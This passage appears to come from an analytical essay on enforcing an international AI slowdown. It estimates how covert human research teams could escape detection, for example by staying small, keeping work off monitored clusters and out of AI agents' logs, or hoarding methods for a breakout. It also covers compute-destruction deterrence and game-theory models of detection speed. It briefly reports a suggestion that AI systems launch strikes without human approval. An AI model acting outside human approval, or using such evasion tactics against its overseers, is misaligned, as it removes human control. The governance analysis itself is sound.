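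Nobody has measured the yearly risk that hidden AI research would be detected. JPMorgan's traders used unofficial channels for more than five years before regulators noticed, even though many people knew. That is consistent with a low yearly risk, but a single such case would also be unsurprising if the risk were 20% a year, since about three projects in ten would still last five years. The regulators also weren't looking for those messages.

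A rough way to estimate the risk of exposure is to count the people who know about the project. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance per year of giving it away, by talking, quitting or making a mistake. A team of five then has a yearly risk of about 5%, and a team of 22 about 20%. The true figure for each person could easily be several times higher or lower, and one person's departure may prompt others to talk.

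A larger team would finish sooner, but probably not soon enough to make up for the added risk of discovery. Under Greenblatt's formula, a team four times as large works about 2.1 times as fast with the same computing power, so if five people need 4.3 years, 20 people need about two. The chance of staying hidden falls from 81% with five people to 67% with 20. An evader who fears discovery should therefore keep the team small and accept the delay, unless the results are likely to lose their value in the meantime.

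The political scientist Jacob Shapiro describes a related trade-off between secrecy and efficiency in terrorist groups and other covert organizations. Their leaders need records and regular communication to keep members working toward the same goal, but both make the group easier to catch. A secret research team would face the same problem. Its engineers work faster if they can discuss failures, compare results and see the reasoning behind a plan, but each of these spreads knowledge of the project. The earlier estimates allowed for secrecy only by doubling the time spent on coordination, so a very cautious team could be slower than they suggest.

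The trade-off is especially bad for the staff route. In the earlier calculation, using a logged agent to design the experiments shortened the project only from 5 years to 4.3. If a team faced a 5% yearly risk of detection without the agent, it would be safer not using one if having the plan in the log raised that risk above 5.8%. Under the assumption most favorable to the staff route, where better planning can largely replace other work, that threshold rises to about 9%. In either case, a team that expects inspectors to read the log carefully has little reason to ask a logged agent for help.

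### Would the evader get ahead of anyone?

The gain from evasion depends on what everyone else does in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study this with a model of two firms. Each firm can develop its technology at any speed from zero to one, and safety measures improve at a fixed speed g. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety measures, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms can avoid this risk by developing at speed g.

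In one version, a firm can see its rival's progress only after a delay of t. A firm that secretly develops at full speed during the delay gains a lead of

t × (1 − g).

The cheater's rival can then start racing too, but the cheater keeps its lead. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms cannot sustain restraint at all. If the risk is moderate, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. If the risk is high enough, they can sustain it however long the delay, because cheating endangers the cheater's own profits.

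The cheater in this model works at full speed. If the cheater instead works alone at retained speed R, the lead becomes t × (R − g). Three years of hidden work under a complete halt (g = 0) would yield a lead of 0.7 years of full-speed progress on the staff route or 1.1 on the combined route. If legal research continued at half of full speed (g = 0.5), the same teams would end up 0.8 or 0.4 years behind the legal developers.

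Evasion looks less attractive under Plan A than under a halt, mainly because legal projects keep advancing under Plan A. Under a halt, the legal frontier doesn't move, so even a slow covert project gets closer to it every year. Rodriguez and Cox make the same point about smuggled chips in their summary of an interview about the plan: a covert project could not keep pace with the projects that everyone can see. But a hidden team could start from the methods that Plan A makes public and add its own. One good unpublished idea would put it ahead until somebody else had the same idea, provided it had chips to use it on.

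The chance of a very large advance also makes slow work more tempting. Most successful ideas save only a few percent of the computing, too little to justify risking prison. But a violator might accept poor odds for an advance as large as the Transformer, which took very little computing to discover. The evidence from small-scale research suggests that such discoveries are rare and that a small team would struggle to recognize one.

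A rival could also steal the result. Choussat and Khoja argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) that a country that raced ahead would soon lose its secrets to spies, hackers and departing employees, and its rival would catch up in algorithms. They add that governments could trace new chips because the supply chain is very concentrated, and could respond to a violation by sabotaging suppliers or restricting exports. These arguments are persuasive for a large national project but less so for five people with an offline workstation, who are a harder target for spies and can keep using their hardware whatever happens to chip exports.

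### Saving results for breakout

A patient evader could avoid code review by keeping a new method off monitored clusters until the agreement collapsed or its government openly broke it and raced ahead. Such a breakout could turn years of slow, hidden work into a sudden lead.

Most of the stored methods would be untested at scale, but a government that took control of its data centers could test them quickly. A test at a thousandth of the size of Grok 4's training run would take about four hours on 100,000 H100s, compared with six years on eight H100s. The government could therefore test ten methods in two days. Training a model like Grok 4 would still take about 174 days on that cluster, or 17 days on a million H100s. A stored method that halved the computing required for training would save 87 days on the smaller cluster and about nine on the larger.

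By Nitze's standard, those savings matter if they leave other countries too little time to respond. Eighty-seven days might change the outcome of a race between evenly matched countries, but would matter much less to a country that already had ten times as many chips as its rival.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* sets out Tom Davidson's view that Plan A would make a breakout much more dangerous. The plan holds back software from about 2030 while the world keeps building data centers. Total computing grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then fails, all those chips become available for automated research at once.

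Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The project's follow-up post, *Plan A*, similarly estimates that cutting computing tenfold makes it six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. The table shows how long an explosion would take at each rate if it would have taken a year without the extra chips.

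| Change in speed for each tenfold change in computing | If the deal fails in 2033 | If it fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The 2040 column extrapolates the estimates over a 10,000-fold increase in computing, far beyond anything researchers have observed. An explosion lasting a few hours seems doubtful, because some experiments and training runs have to happen in sequence however many chips are available. The 2033 column requires less extrapolation and still leaves inspectors only weeks.

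An international consortium would decide which published algorithms were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could immediately use all the banned ones, as well as idle chips, to speed up an explosion. With so many published methods available, a violator would have less need for a secret store of its own. But every country would have the published methods, so only secret ones would give the violator an algorithmic advantage. If a secret method had the same effect as doubling the number of chips, it would cut the 15-day explosion in the table to nine days.

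Plan A would deter cheating with a threat called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. American data centers would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival country could reach them. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the rival government. If one country cheated, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the cheater's data centers.

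Forethought gives three reasons to doubt that this would work. Detecting the violation could take days, by which time the intelligence explosion might be half over and the violator could have copied the results elsewhere. Destroying the data centers could take too long, especially if the violator had disabled the shutdown mechanism and sent troops to defend them. Davidson worries most about the third reason, that the injured country might choose to join the race instead of acting. If it acted, it would lose its own data centers in the exchange. To stop the violator from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

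This is a more extreme form of the Heritage Foundation's point about detection. A threat that nobody expects the other side to carry out adds little to L, however good the inspectors are. Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could launch the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's economy.

He leans toward the opposite design, which would freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. This would leave less built-up potential for a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but hidden projects could copy more of the progress. To limit this copying, he would favor algorithms that work well only at large scale and software that runs badly on unapproved hardware. The AI Futures Project says limits on computing would be easier to enforce than its own plan and wants someone to work out a full scenario.

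The two designs protect against different evaders. Plan A gives a team with a few workstations relatively little new software, but it leaves an enormous number of chips available to a government that breaks the deal. Freezing chips slows that government's breakout but helps the small team. MIRI's draft restricts both chips and software, although a government could still seize the existing data centers.

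### Which violators would try it?

An AI company would gain mostly commercially from evasion, and it could lose its license, its data centers and its executives' freedom if caught. Its yearly risk of discovery is also relatively high. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, and the two want foreign inspectors to have access to these records. An engineer who wrote code by hand to keep it out of the agents' log would then leave a record anyway. A company also cannot decide when a breakout happens, so it might store a method for years without ever being able to use it. Under a well-enforced ban, the slowdown probably makes evasion not worth attempting for most companies.

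If the agreement restricts only automated research, the staff route may be legal. In that case L is zero, and any gain makes the route worthwhile, even though the company would still lose most of the speed of automation.

A covert state project has much more to gain and may face a lower risk of discovery. Its government also decides when to break the agreement. Small machines would be a cheap but perhaps minor addition to such a project. A reply to the AI Futures Project's post quotes the group's estimate that a well-run Chinese effort could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing before the deal began. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before allowing for later detection.

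A government without a hidden data center might still keep 20 researchers working in secret as insurance. It would have even more reason to if it believed its rival was doing the same, since the rival could gain a lead during a halt. The main restraint might be fear of what the research could produce. The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* supports this when the risk is high and the firms know it, but a government may believe its own researchers would be careful.

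Rogue academics have the least chance of success. Suppose a group of them needs 3.1 years, faces a 5% risk each year of being caught by inspectors, and has a one-in-20 chance of finding anything important. For the attempt to be worthwhile, they would have to value the finding about 3.4 times as much as they would value not getting caught. Someone who mainly wanted money would look for another way to make it, but someone driven by ideology or curiosity might not make the calculation at all. These researchers could do little with a dangerous method themselves, but they could publish it, and then anyone with a large hidden cluster could use it.

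### Faster detection can also weaken cooperation

Negotiators would naturally respond by trying to detect violations sooner, but a game-theory result that Clark described in *Import AI 468* suggests that faster information can sometimes make cooperation harder. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms developing a technology that could end both their businesses. In the part of the model that concerns trust, each firm would prefer to stop if the other did. But there is a random delay before each learns that its rival has stopped, and each suspects that the rival may be a type that never stops.

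The two firms can agree to stop on the same date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears the news. Faster news makes stopping first safer, but it also makes it more tempting to break a joint agreement by continuing until the rival's stop is confirmed. Waiting for confirmation is dangerous when it takes a long time, because the race continues, but when confirmation arrives quickly, waiting adds little danger and each firm prefers to let the other stop first.

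The paper works through an example in which the race would last one unit of time, on average, before disaster. Let ℓ be the odds that the rival is willing to stop, and let n be one divided by the average delay of the news. With the example's values, and news that isn't extremely slow, the joint agreement holds only if

ℓ ≥ 0.087 × (n + 0.6).

As the news gets faster, n rises and the firms need more trust. The table shows the results for ℓ = 0.09, meaning each firm gives the other about an 8% chance of being willing to stop.

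| Average delay of the news | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 | Firms willing to stop may do so together at once, or both may race until disaster |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 | Both race until disaster |
| Less than 0.56 | Stopping first becomes worthwhile, and the firms are less likely to race forever as news gets faster |

Halving the delay from 3 to 1.5 would therefore remove the only chance of stopping. Cutting it to well under 0.56 would only partly restore cooperation. Even if news arrived instantly, two firms both willing to stop might still race forever in up to 30% of cases.

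In this example, the reversal occurs only if each firm thinks there is roughly a 7% to 12% chance that the other is willing to stop. Above that range, stopping first becomes worthwhile before joint stopping breaks down. Governments that had negotiated a treaty would presumably trust each other more than that, though they might not a few years later. Stopping is also permanent in the model, but a government could restart its research.

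In this model, "detection" means learning, always correctly, that a rival has stopped. Attested logs could make this possible for a data center, for example by proving that its research agents had been idle for a month. But they could not prove that the company's engineers and workstations had stopped too. A rival that knew research could continue through staff and small machines would have reason to doubt that the company had stopped, even if its logs were perfect.
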